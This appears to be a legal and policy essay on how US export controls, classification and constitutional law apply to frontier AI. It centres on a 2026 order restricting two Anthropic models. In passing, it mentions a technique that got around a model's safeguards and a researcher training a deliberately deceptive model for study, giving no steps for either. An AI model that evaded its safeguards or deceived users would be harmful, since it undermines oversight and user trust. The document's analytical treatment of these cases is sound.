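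Commerce's strongest reply would be that distillation lets a foreign customer gain some of the technology through access alone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still don't cover release of the program. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation.

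The department had a fairly good case for controlling the weights and a poor one for a worldwide ban on customers. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also cut off software developers in Canada.

### How the order ended

Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

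By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. The government had therefore used an order about two existing models to get commitments on later ones as well. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

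No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under every statute it might rely on, and that the Berman Amendment protected the models as informational materials. The last argument was weak against this order because Commerce was relying on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no exemption for informational materials. Legion dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

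### How the order differed from classification

The June order restricted access by nationality and did not require a clearance or a need to know. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American who had never had a background check could lawfully have used Fable, while a British engineer whom Anthropic had vetted and employed for years could not. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But even a much smaller share could include people whom a company can't easily replace.

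The order also left people free to talk. Anthropic announced it within hours, described its scope and disputed the reasons for it. The company later published an outline of the Amazon technique and a list of other models that could do the same thing. If the technique had been classified and Anthropic had learned of it through cleared staff, those staff could have gone to prison for publishing the outline.

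Secrecy mostly protected the government's own reasoning. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that there was no public threshold, written finding or independent review. He also says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order was in force. The administration didn't need export law for that, since the unit works for the government.

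The controls lasted 18 days. An official who classifies a document normally sets a date for declassification, often ten years later and sometimes 25. Lutnick set no end date, so the order could have lasted much longer. It was probably short because it was so disruptive. When hundreds of millions of people lose access to a product, they complain immediately, but few people will notice if one research method stays classified while the company keeps selling its other products.

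Anthropic also had no independent body to appeal to. It could negotiate, sue, or apply for a licence from the department that had issued the order. Congress has exempted the department's export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to make the harder argument that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The appeals panel for classified information is very slow, but it includes officials from agencies other than the one that made the decision. Rasser proposes a statute under which an emergency order would lapse unless the government produced an independently validated finding within 30 days.

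### What the three powers could do to a private discovery

The laboratory in the earlier example halves the cost of training a frontier model and tells thirty employees how. Under the Defense Production Act, the government might be able to make the laboratory report the method, although a company could dispute whether the act's information power covers this kind of private research. The government could also order a model made with the method, but the act wouldn't let it stop the laboratory from publishing the method.

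Emergency economic powers could stop the laboratory from doing business with a sanctioned Chinese company. They would do little to restrict a finished paper, because of the information exemption, or discussion among the thirty employees if all were American.

Export control would come closest to secrecy. The Commerce Department could send the laboratory a letter requiring a licence before anyone explained the method to a foreign colleague. Explaining unpublished technology to a foreigner is an ordinary deemed export, so the department wouldn't have to argue that using a chatbot is an export. A laboratory with many foreign researchers might respond by limiting the method to a few Americans, which would look a lot like a classified compartment.

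Export controls can currently keep a method from foreigners only while the laboratory that owns it chooses to keep it secret, because the rules exclude published technology and the owner generally doesn't need a licence to post the method online. The Commerce Department could try to narrow this exclusion without going to Congress, since the exclusion is in the department's own regulations, but it would then face a First Amendment challenge.

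## Free speech and property objections

A law or regulation that kept AI research secret would have to comply with the Constitution. Researchers who wanted to publish would rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Companies that wanted to keep selling a model would also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property and to follow due process of law before depriving anyone of property. A court could strike down a secrecy rule on speech grounds, but a successful property claim would usually only require the government to compensate the company.

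The speech objection has four steps. First, AI research or model weights are speech. Second, a secrecy rule is a prior restraint, meaning it bans speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Third, courts almost always strike down prior restraints. Fourth, AI doesn't fit the narrow exception for national security. If any step is wrong, the objection fails or becomes much weaker.

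### Whether code is speech

The leading cases on whether code is speech began with encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export law treated encryption as a munition, and the State Department refused to let him publish either. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him, holding that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech because cryptographers use code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute ended before it could rule.

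Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, but that judges should consider what the code does when they decide whether a restriction is valid. It sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny, which a restriction passes if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

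Restrictions on code often survive First Amendment review. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit presumed that even object code is speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any information it conveyed.

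The Third Circuit's decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) gives programmers less protection. A company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns had challenged a state law against distributing them to unlicensed people. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that they are using the code to communicate ideas. Quoting the law professor Orin Kerr, the court reasoned that an act such as robbing a bank isn't speech just because it teaches someone how to do it. It said judges should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it hadn't explained what its files expressed.

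*Junger* binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and *Corley* binds those in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The 2026 ruling binds those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. *Bernstein*, the precedent that Silicon Valley cites most, no longer binds any court, including those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Supreme Court has never decided whether code is speech. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned it to settle the question, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and lists no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

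### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms in a training recipe but not the weights. Engineers write, discuss and revise training algorithms in readable languages such as Python. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the weights instruct a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code. They overstate *Bernstein* when they say the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech, because the panel left that question open. *Corley* also protects object code in some settings. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects weights, although their conclusion is still probably right.

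Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches the same conclusion. He points out that a beginner can follow a toy model's source code, but an expert can't tell what its weights mean without running or analysing the model. He allows some exceptions. Posting weights as a protest against regulation would carry a message. A restriction on weights might also stop people from using a model at all. The government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

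The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, applied the slogan "code is speech" to the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, arguing that free expression requires access to such AI tools. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which focuses on model output, criticises a judge who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". It warns that if such output is not speech, the government could dictate what it may or must contain.

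The argument from users' rights is stronger than the claim that weights are speech. The Supreme Court has long held that people have a right to receive information, including foreign propaganda sent by mail. An order that shut down a popular model would arguably violate that right. But the argument is little help against an order to keep the weights secret, because customers could still use the model as before.

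Some model weights have a fairly strong claim to protection as speech. A safety researcher might train a small model to deceive its users, then post the weights so that other researchers can examine them and test her scientific findings. This is close to the kind of communication the Third Circuit asks for. A company that posts its flagship model for customers to run would find this harder to argue, so the researcher would be a better plaintiff. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wants supporters of AI speech rights to look for good test cases instead of repeating that code is speech.

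### Bans before publication

American courts have treated prior restraints with suspicion since at least *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Officials had used a state law against scandalous newspapers to shut down a Minneapolis weekly that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down, five to four, but said that in wartime the government might still stop someone from publishing troopship sailing dates or troop locations. The national security exception comes from that remark.

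The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to classified material in 1971 in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, better known as the Pentagon Papers case. The *Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked for orders to stop them from printing it. The newspapers won, six to three. The court's opinion, only a few sentences long, said the government hadn't met its "heavy burden" of justifying such orders, and all nine justices wrote separate opinions.

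The test that lawyers now use comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. He thought some of the documents should have stayed secret, but he couldn't say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole court, but only one other justice, Byron White, joined Stewart's opinion. A future court could therefore relax the test without overruling a majority opinion.

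The prior restraint test applies when the government tries to stop publication, not when it classifies a document. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *Times* got them, and as Mark and Scher note, the restraint came only when the government went to court. Marking a private AI research paper as classified might likewise have little effect until officials sought an injunction or a statute required their approval for publication.

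Such a statute would be a licensing scheme. Courts allow some licensing of speech, but they expect clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models could meet these conditions. They are less confident about classifying research, which they call a "classic" prior restraint. A review board that took months over a paper and kept its criteria secret would probably fail even the more lenient licensing standard.

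Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack. The decision would help defend a ban on teaching AI methods to a hostile army, but it would be less help in defending a ban on publishing them, because the court stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects.

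### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is the closest precedent for stopping a private person from publishing technical ideas. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. In February 1979, his editors at *The Progressive* sent his article to the Department of Energy to check the facts. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could print the rest. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

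Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found that it contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that weren't public, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists who, in the late 1930s, overlooked a simple fact about chain reactions, an error that no physicist spotted for about a year. He thought the remaining secrets still slowed other countries down, because only five had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

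Warren treated the article differently from the Pentagon Papers because the Papers were historical, the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment, and no statute had covered them. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, expressly allowed an injunction against the article. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

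Judge Warren offered to send the dispute to five mediators with security clearances, including weapons scientists and people from the media. The two sides didn't agree, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction. The magazine appealed, but in September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the case left no binding precedent.

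Advocates of AI secrecy can cite the case but cannot rely on it heavily. Warren treated a faster foreign weapons programme as immediate harm, although a bomb might have taken years to build. If other judges read "immediate" that loosely, they might ban publication of a method that saved a rival a year of AI research. But Warren was considering a weapon that governments had already tested. His comparison of the two mistakes also has no obvious limit, because it would justify almost any ban if the possible disaster were large enough, however unlikely.

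### Evidence that could meet the test

A ban on publishing a practical way to break encryption that banks and armies still use is probably the clearest example of a valid restraint. Attackers could start using the method within hours of publication, and nobody could make the messages they read secret again. But the government would need consistent evidence, and a researcher's lawyer would quote the officials who saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in the weaknesses that the NSA revealed in December 2026.

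Test results might also justify an order about a particular model. Suppose a controlled experiment found that people with ordinary scientific training could complete most steps of making a dangerous virus with the model's help, while similar people using other models and the internet could not. This would be good evidence that posting the weights would be dangerous, but the evidence would be weak if freely available models helped about as much. EFF makes this kind of argument about Mythos, whose hacking abilities it considers at most a modest improvement on other models.

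A general training method is much harder to fit into Stewart's test, because before any harm occurred a hostile state would have to read the paper, find the chips, train a model for months and decide to use it. The government might still persuade a judge if it could show that a particular rival lacked only this method, and that other researchers were unlikely to discover it soon. Mark and Scher accept that a restraint on AI research would need hard evidence, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

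### Four disclosures

Suppose Congress passed a statute letting the government seek injunctions against the release of frontier AI information, and four people with no government contracts challenged it.

A founder who wanted to post her company's newest weights online would probably lose a free speech challenge to a secrecy law that barred her from doing so. A court might hold that the weights aren't speech. Even if it decided they were, it could follow *Corley* and uphold a restriction aimed at what the model can do. She would have a better chance if equally capable weights were already public, or if officials had singled out her company because of its politics.

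If a laboratory wanted to publish its training recipe without the weights, the paper would be ordinary scientific speech, and the government would have to meet something like Stewart's test to stop it. The government would probably lose unless the paper contained a specific dangerous detail, and even then a court might let the laboratory publish the rest. The laboratory's source code is a closer question. *Junger* would give it some protection, and in the Third Circuit the laboratory could show that other researchers read such code to understand the method.

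A conference talk is at least as well protected as the paper, but the speaker has less time to challenge an order blocking it. An official who reads the programme on Friday can ask a court for a temporary order before a talk on Sunday. In 2008 a federal judge issued such an order against three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who planned to describe flaws in Boston's subway cards at a hacking conference. Another judge let it lapse ten days later, after the conference had ended. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan warned courts not to treat even the brief orders issued there as a model. Judges may still prefer to delay a talk briefly rather than risk allowing a harmful disclosure that they can't undo.

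A former employee might plan to explain her old employer's method to a friend at a rival company. If she promised to keep it secret, the employer can ask a court to enforce the promise, and a free speech defense rarely succeeds. The government has a similar claim only if she also promised the government secrecy, as the former CIA officer Frank Snepp had. Otherwise, to stop her, it would have to know about the conversation in advance and meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. In practice, it would rely on the threat of punishment afterwards, which prior restraint doctrine doesn't prevent.

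### Trade secrets as property

A company barred from publishing or selling its work may still have a claim for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property if state law does. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets in such data. A later law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court said this could be a taking of trade secrets submitted under the earlier guarantee. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, because it knew the new terms.

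*Monsanto* concerned disclosure, which destroys a secret. Classification protects the secret but restricts what its owner can do with it. The decision would apply most directly if the government took a company's method and shared it with cleared rivals. A company that could keep its method but not sell the resulting model would have to argue that the government had taken its right to use its property.

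xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has already made a *Monsanto*-style argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Goodwin (2026), it says that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. xAI has appealed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, LawAI notes, which makes it harder to argue that the law destroys a company's secrets.

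Courts use three main tests to decide whether the government has taken property. The government must usually pay if it physically takes property, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to raisins that growers had to hand over. Owners are also usually due compensation if a regulation leaves their land with no economic use, but the court has warned that owners of other property should expect more regulation. Most claims come under the third test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. Penn Central lost its claim over being barred from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, partly because it could still run the station.

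The government would have several defences. In 1942 it closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more important mines, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. After the government blocked commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel for fear of spreading bomb material, a federal appeals court refused compensation to a company that had built a reprocessing plant in South Carolina. Officials would say that nobody has a right to sell something that endangers the country. They could also say that AI companies have known since at least June 2026 that the government may restrict a model, so investors in later models took that risk.

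### One year off the market

Suppose the government bars a company from selling a new model to the public for one year, but lets it use the model for its own research and sell it to approved government customers. Without the ban, the model would have brought in $8 billion in its first year. With it, government customers pay $1.5 billion, and other customers spend $4 billion on the company's older model instead, so the company loses $2.5 billion in revenue that year. By the time the ban ends, rivals have caught up, and later sales are less profitable. These figures and the profits below are invented.

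| Profit, in billions of dollars | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| First-year sales of the new model | 5 | 1 |
| Later sales of the new model | 2 | 1 |
| Extra sales of the older model | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 7 | 4.5 |

The company would say that the new model lost $5 billion of its $7 billion value, or 71 per cent. The government would count the older model too and put the loss at $2.5 billion. If the whole company is worth $500 billion, that is 0.5 per cent of its value. The company's claim would therefore depend heavily on whether the relevant property is the model or the whole company. Even a 71 per cent loss might not entitle it to compensation. In 1915 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Los Angeles brickmaker whose land had lost more than 90 per cent of its value.

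The time limit would also help the government. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building wasn't automatically a taking, although it suggested judges should be sceptical of freezes longer than a year. In this example, a court would most likely award no compensation.

If the company won, a court would probably base the award on what a buyer would have paid for the right to sell the model that year, not on the lost revenue. Suppose a buyer who expected $5 billion in profit would have paid $4 billion. After subtracting the $1 billion that the company still earned from government customers, the award would be $3 billion. The company would ask for another $1 billion because later sales were worth less, and the government would try to subtract the profit from the older model. If the company's lawyers gave it a 10% chance of winning $3 billion, the claim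 would be worth about $300 million, far less than the company had lost.

A shorter ban would give the company an even weaker claim. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June 2026 export order as the first government action to suspend general access to a model. But it lasted only 18 days, and the government could say that Anthropic chose the full shutdown itself.

### When the evidence is secret

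Due process normally requires the government to tell a company the case against it and let the company respond. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible problem for a licensing scheme, provided the law makes clear what right a company has to develop a model and when that right begins. This seems reasonable if the company can read the reasons for a refusal, but it is less reassuring if those reasons are classified.

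In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, but had no right to the classified part. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit had asked for somewhat more in the case of a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, saying that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance see the evidence.

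Neither solution would work well for AI. A company given only the summary "the method poses a serious cyber risk" would have nothing specific to answer. A cleared lawyer could read the details but couldn't discuss them with the researchers who invented the method and could best explain why the government was wrong. In the *Progressive* case, defense lawyers similarly couldn't discuss parts of the case with the defendants, who had refused clearances because the conditions would have stopped them from publishing.

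The rule also has to be clear enough to follow. The Third Circuit rejected an argument that New Jersey's gun-file law was too vague, partly because the law named the kinds of file it covered. A statute that punished researchers for publishing methods above a classified threshold would be much easier to challenge, since they couldn't know whether they had crossed it.

Secrecy can also stop a company from getting compensation. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors argued that the Pentagon shouldn't have been able to cancel their stealth aircraft contract for default because it had caused delays by withholding secret information. The Supreme Court held that trying that defence would reveal state secrets, and it left both sides where they had been when the suit began. The ruling was about contracts, so judges might treat a constitutional claim differently. But if they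 followed the ruling, a company whose model the government had classified could lose its claim because the proof was secret. Congress could reduce that risk by writing closed hearings and a compensation procedure into any AI secrecy statute.

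## Which AI information would be classified

If Congress passed a secrecy act that covered private AI work, an official would have to write its classification guide. The guide would have to be specific enough for an engineer to tell whether it covers a given file, so an entry like "frontier AI: Secret" would be too vague. The table gives one possible entry for each kind of information, with invented wording.

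| Information | Possible entry in the guide |
|---|---|
| Weights | Any file from which someone could recover the weights of a listed model: Secret |
| Training recipe | Any unpublished method that at least halves the computing needed to reach a given level of capability: Secret |
| Training data | The sources used and their proportions: Confidential. Documents that were already public: unclassified |
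| Evaluation results | The steps by which a model completed a hacking or weapons task: Secret. Its overall score: unclassified |
| Discovered vulnerabilities | An unrepaired flaw in widely used software: Secret until a repair is available |
| Thresholds | The test questions and the passing score: Secret. The subjects tested: unclassified |

### What each entry would protect

Model weights are the easiest information to describe in a classification guide, because the guide can name the model and a file either contains its weights or doesn't. The case for secrecy is also strong, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But a company has to load the weights onto thousands of machines to serve customers, often in another company's data centre, and everyone with access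 to the weights would need a clearance. A rule requiring encryption and guards would protect the same files with less disruption. The guide would also have to address compressed copies and the copies engineers save during training, some of which are much weaker than the finished model.

The entry for training recipes would cause the most trouble. Arnold wants the state to enforce secrecy for "novel algorithms and architectures" even in his middle tier of risk, so his version would reach well beyond the most dangerous models. The argument for this is that a good method helps a rival build every later model. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, to develop. Advocates could say that chip controls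 will never stop work that needs so few chips, so secrecy is the only way to slow it. The low chip requirement also means that many outsiders could find the same methods.

An engineer often couldn't apply the halving rule in the table. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important methods help by different amounts at different scales. The engineer might discuss an idea with friends for months before a large training run showed that it had been Secret from the start.

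Keeping training data secret would hide which sources a developer found useful and make it harder for an attacker to plant misleading text where the developer will collect it. However, much of the data is other people's public writing. Authors want to know whether a company used their books, and researchers want to know whether a model's training data included the test questions. A classification guide can distinguish the documents from the list of sources fairly clearly, but a federal rule that hid the list could conflict with California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their sources.

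Evaluation results can show an attacker which requests work. The Law Reform Institute, which tested whether public models would produce controlled military information, kept the categories it tested secret for this reason, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. But if developers and officials withhold everything, nobody else can check their safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting such claims on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The guide can partly meet this objection by allowing the release of scores and classifying only the steps, but a score is hard to verify without the steps.

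The case for keeping software vulnerabilities secret is strong, but only until they are repaired. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Attackers could have used a published list immediately. But the people who repair software include volunteers and foreigners, and most of them couldn't lawfully see the flaws if they were classified. Executive Order 14409 instead set up a clearinghouse to check flaws and distribute repairs with private companies' help. An intelligence agency might also prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired and use them against foreign networks. A classification guide can describe a particular flaw precisely, and the repair provides a natural end date, so ordinary confidentiality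 until then would probably give most of the protection that classification would.

### Compute, capability or an official's decision

The entry for weights refers to a "listed model", so there must be a way to decide which models are listed. The decision could depend on the computing used to train a model, its performance on a test, or an official's judgment about that model alone. The case of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted for 18 days in June 2026, shows how each method can go wrong.

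A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it would know in advance whether it needed cleared staff and guarded machines. But compute doesn't show what a model has learned. By Anthropic's account, its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration Amazon's researchers got from Fable. If Haiku took much less compute to train, as seems likely, a threshold between the two would have covered Fable but missed a model that could produce the same demonstration. It would also cover a large model trained only to forecast the weather.

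Measured capability is closer to what officials care about, but the result depends on who does the measuring and how hard they try. Fable's weights were the same on 12 June as at its release on 9 June, but the government's view of the danger had changed because someone had found a way around the safeguards. Fable might have passed a test of the product with its safeguards on, while a test of the underlying model would have given the same result for Fable and Mythos 5, which were the same model. A test that required only what Amazon demonstrated would have covered Haiku too. Developers also get the final result only after training, when staff without security clearance may have been handling the weights for months.

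An official can consider things that no test measures, such as whether a hostile state is trying to get the model. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The word "now" suggests that the risks had changed, but he didn't publish a measure of them, so other developers couldn't tell whether their next model would be restricted. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after a similar government request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Case-by-case decisions also make it easier to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

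The three approaches would work better together than alone. A compute threshold could determine who has to report a model, and a capability test could determine which models get a closer look. An official would then have to give written reasons for classifying a model. This wouldn't help much with training recipes, since a recipe has no training compute of its own and can't be tested for capabilities.

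### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

When a compute threshold like the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order is first set, nearly every model on the market falls below it. Ordinary commercial models later pass it as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them.

A capability threshold has the same problem for a different reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate, close to Aschenbrenner's, that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Within a few years, small companies could build models with a skill that only the most expensive model had when officials wrote the rule, and cheap products would probably include it.

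Officials could raise a compute threshold over time to exempt ordinary products, but this would also exempt increasingly capable models, because each operation achieves more than it used to. To keep the same limit on capability, they would have to lower the threshold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach that limit. If the threefold annual trend continued for four years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

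Some ordinary models already exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download both. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they want to stop progress towards superintelligence and nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. A secrecy law with the same limit would classify models that are already on thousands of private computers.

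A relative rule, such as "the three most capable American models", wouldn't go out of date in this way. But a model's status would then depend on what competitors released, and a developer might have to classify its product because a rival's launch had been delayed.

### The research that Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the same draft agreement is probably the most detailed attempt so far to define which AI research a government should restrict. It covers four kinds of work:

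- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing required
- methods of training across scattered computers, or of otherwise avoiding the agreement's limits and monitoring
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general capabilities. An international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which governments would have to stop people from doing, teaching, publishing or funding. Each member country would have a representative in the division that defined these categories, and the body could later change the definitions.

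Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting information by subject before anyone has produced it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The comparison is useful, but the nuclear act let cleared scientists keep designing bombs and controlled whom they could tell, while Article VIII would stop the most dangerous AI research altogether. Article VIII would also require countries to make controlled research available to an international division that included Chinese representatives. Most American advocates of secrecy want above all to keep such research from China.

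The wording is also much vaguer than the nuclear definition. A physicist can usually tell whether a paper concerns the design of a bomb, but deciding whether research would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence requires predicting its effects. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows how hard that prediction can be. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which sounds like a particular application, so a regulator might well have allowed the paper to be published. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress.

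The drafters rely on the international division to answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the text of the article doesn't settle what the categories cover. Scher's 2026 paper proposes 28 ways to check compliance but deliberately leaves open which research a government should restrict. Some of those checks, such as reviewing papers before publication, would be difficult to carry out until somebody had decided that.

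### What counts as derived from a classified model

If officials classify the weights of one model, the "parent", everyone who works with it has to decide whether each new product contains or reveals the secret.

A military hospital with cleared staff might fine-tune a classified parent model on patient notes. The staff would have to classify the new copy, however harmless the notes were, because it consists mostly of the parent's weights, slightly changed. If they stored the changes in a separate small file, the classification guide could leave that file unclassified because it does nothing without the parent, but an official would still have to check whether the file's dimensions revealed something about the parent's design. If the hospital removed the hacking skills that had made the parent secret, a cautious official would still keep the copy classified, because a little further training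 can sometimes restore a skill that developers thought they had removed.

A distilled model is harder to classify because it learns from the parent model's answers and needn't contain any of the parent's weights. If the government lets the public buy those answers, each one is presumably unclassified, but a million of them may pass on much of the parent's ability. Leading developers don't release even their older models openly, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A classification guide could try to set a maximum number of answers, but ten thousand well-chosen ones may teach more than a million ordinary ones. It would make more sense to test the distilled model itself, regardless of which model it learned from, though the guide wouldn't bind companies in China under either approach.

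A paper that reports only that the parent model scored 92 per cent on a public mathematics test reveals no method or weights. Rivals would learn that such a score is possible, which may persuade them to keep trying, but that is a weak reason for secrecy if customers can see for themselves how good the model is. Adding the size of the training run might cause more concern, because the two numbers together would show how efficient the secret training method was. The guide could allow publication of the score alone but classify the two numbers together, as nuclear rules already permit.

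The last case is a method that an AI system discovers by itself. Suppose a company has AI agents running experiments on an unclassified project, and one of them finds a way to halve training costs. Nobody has drawn on a classified source, so classifying the method wouldn't be derivative classification, and a purely private method would fail the ownership test in the current executive order.

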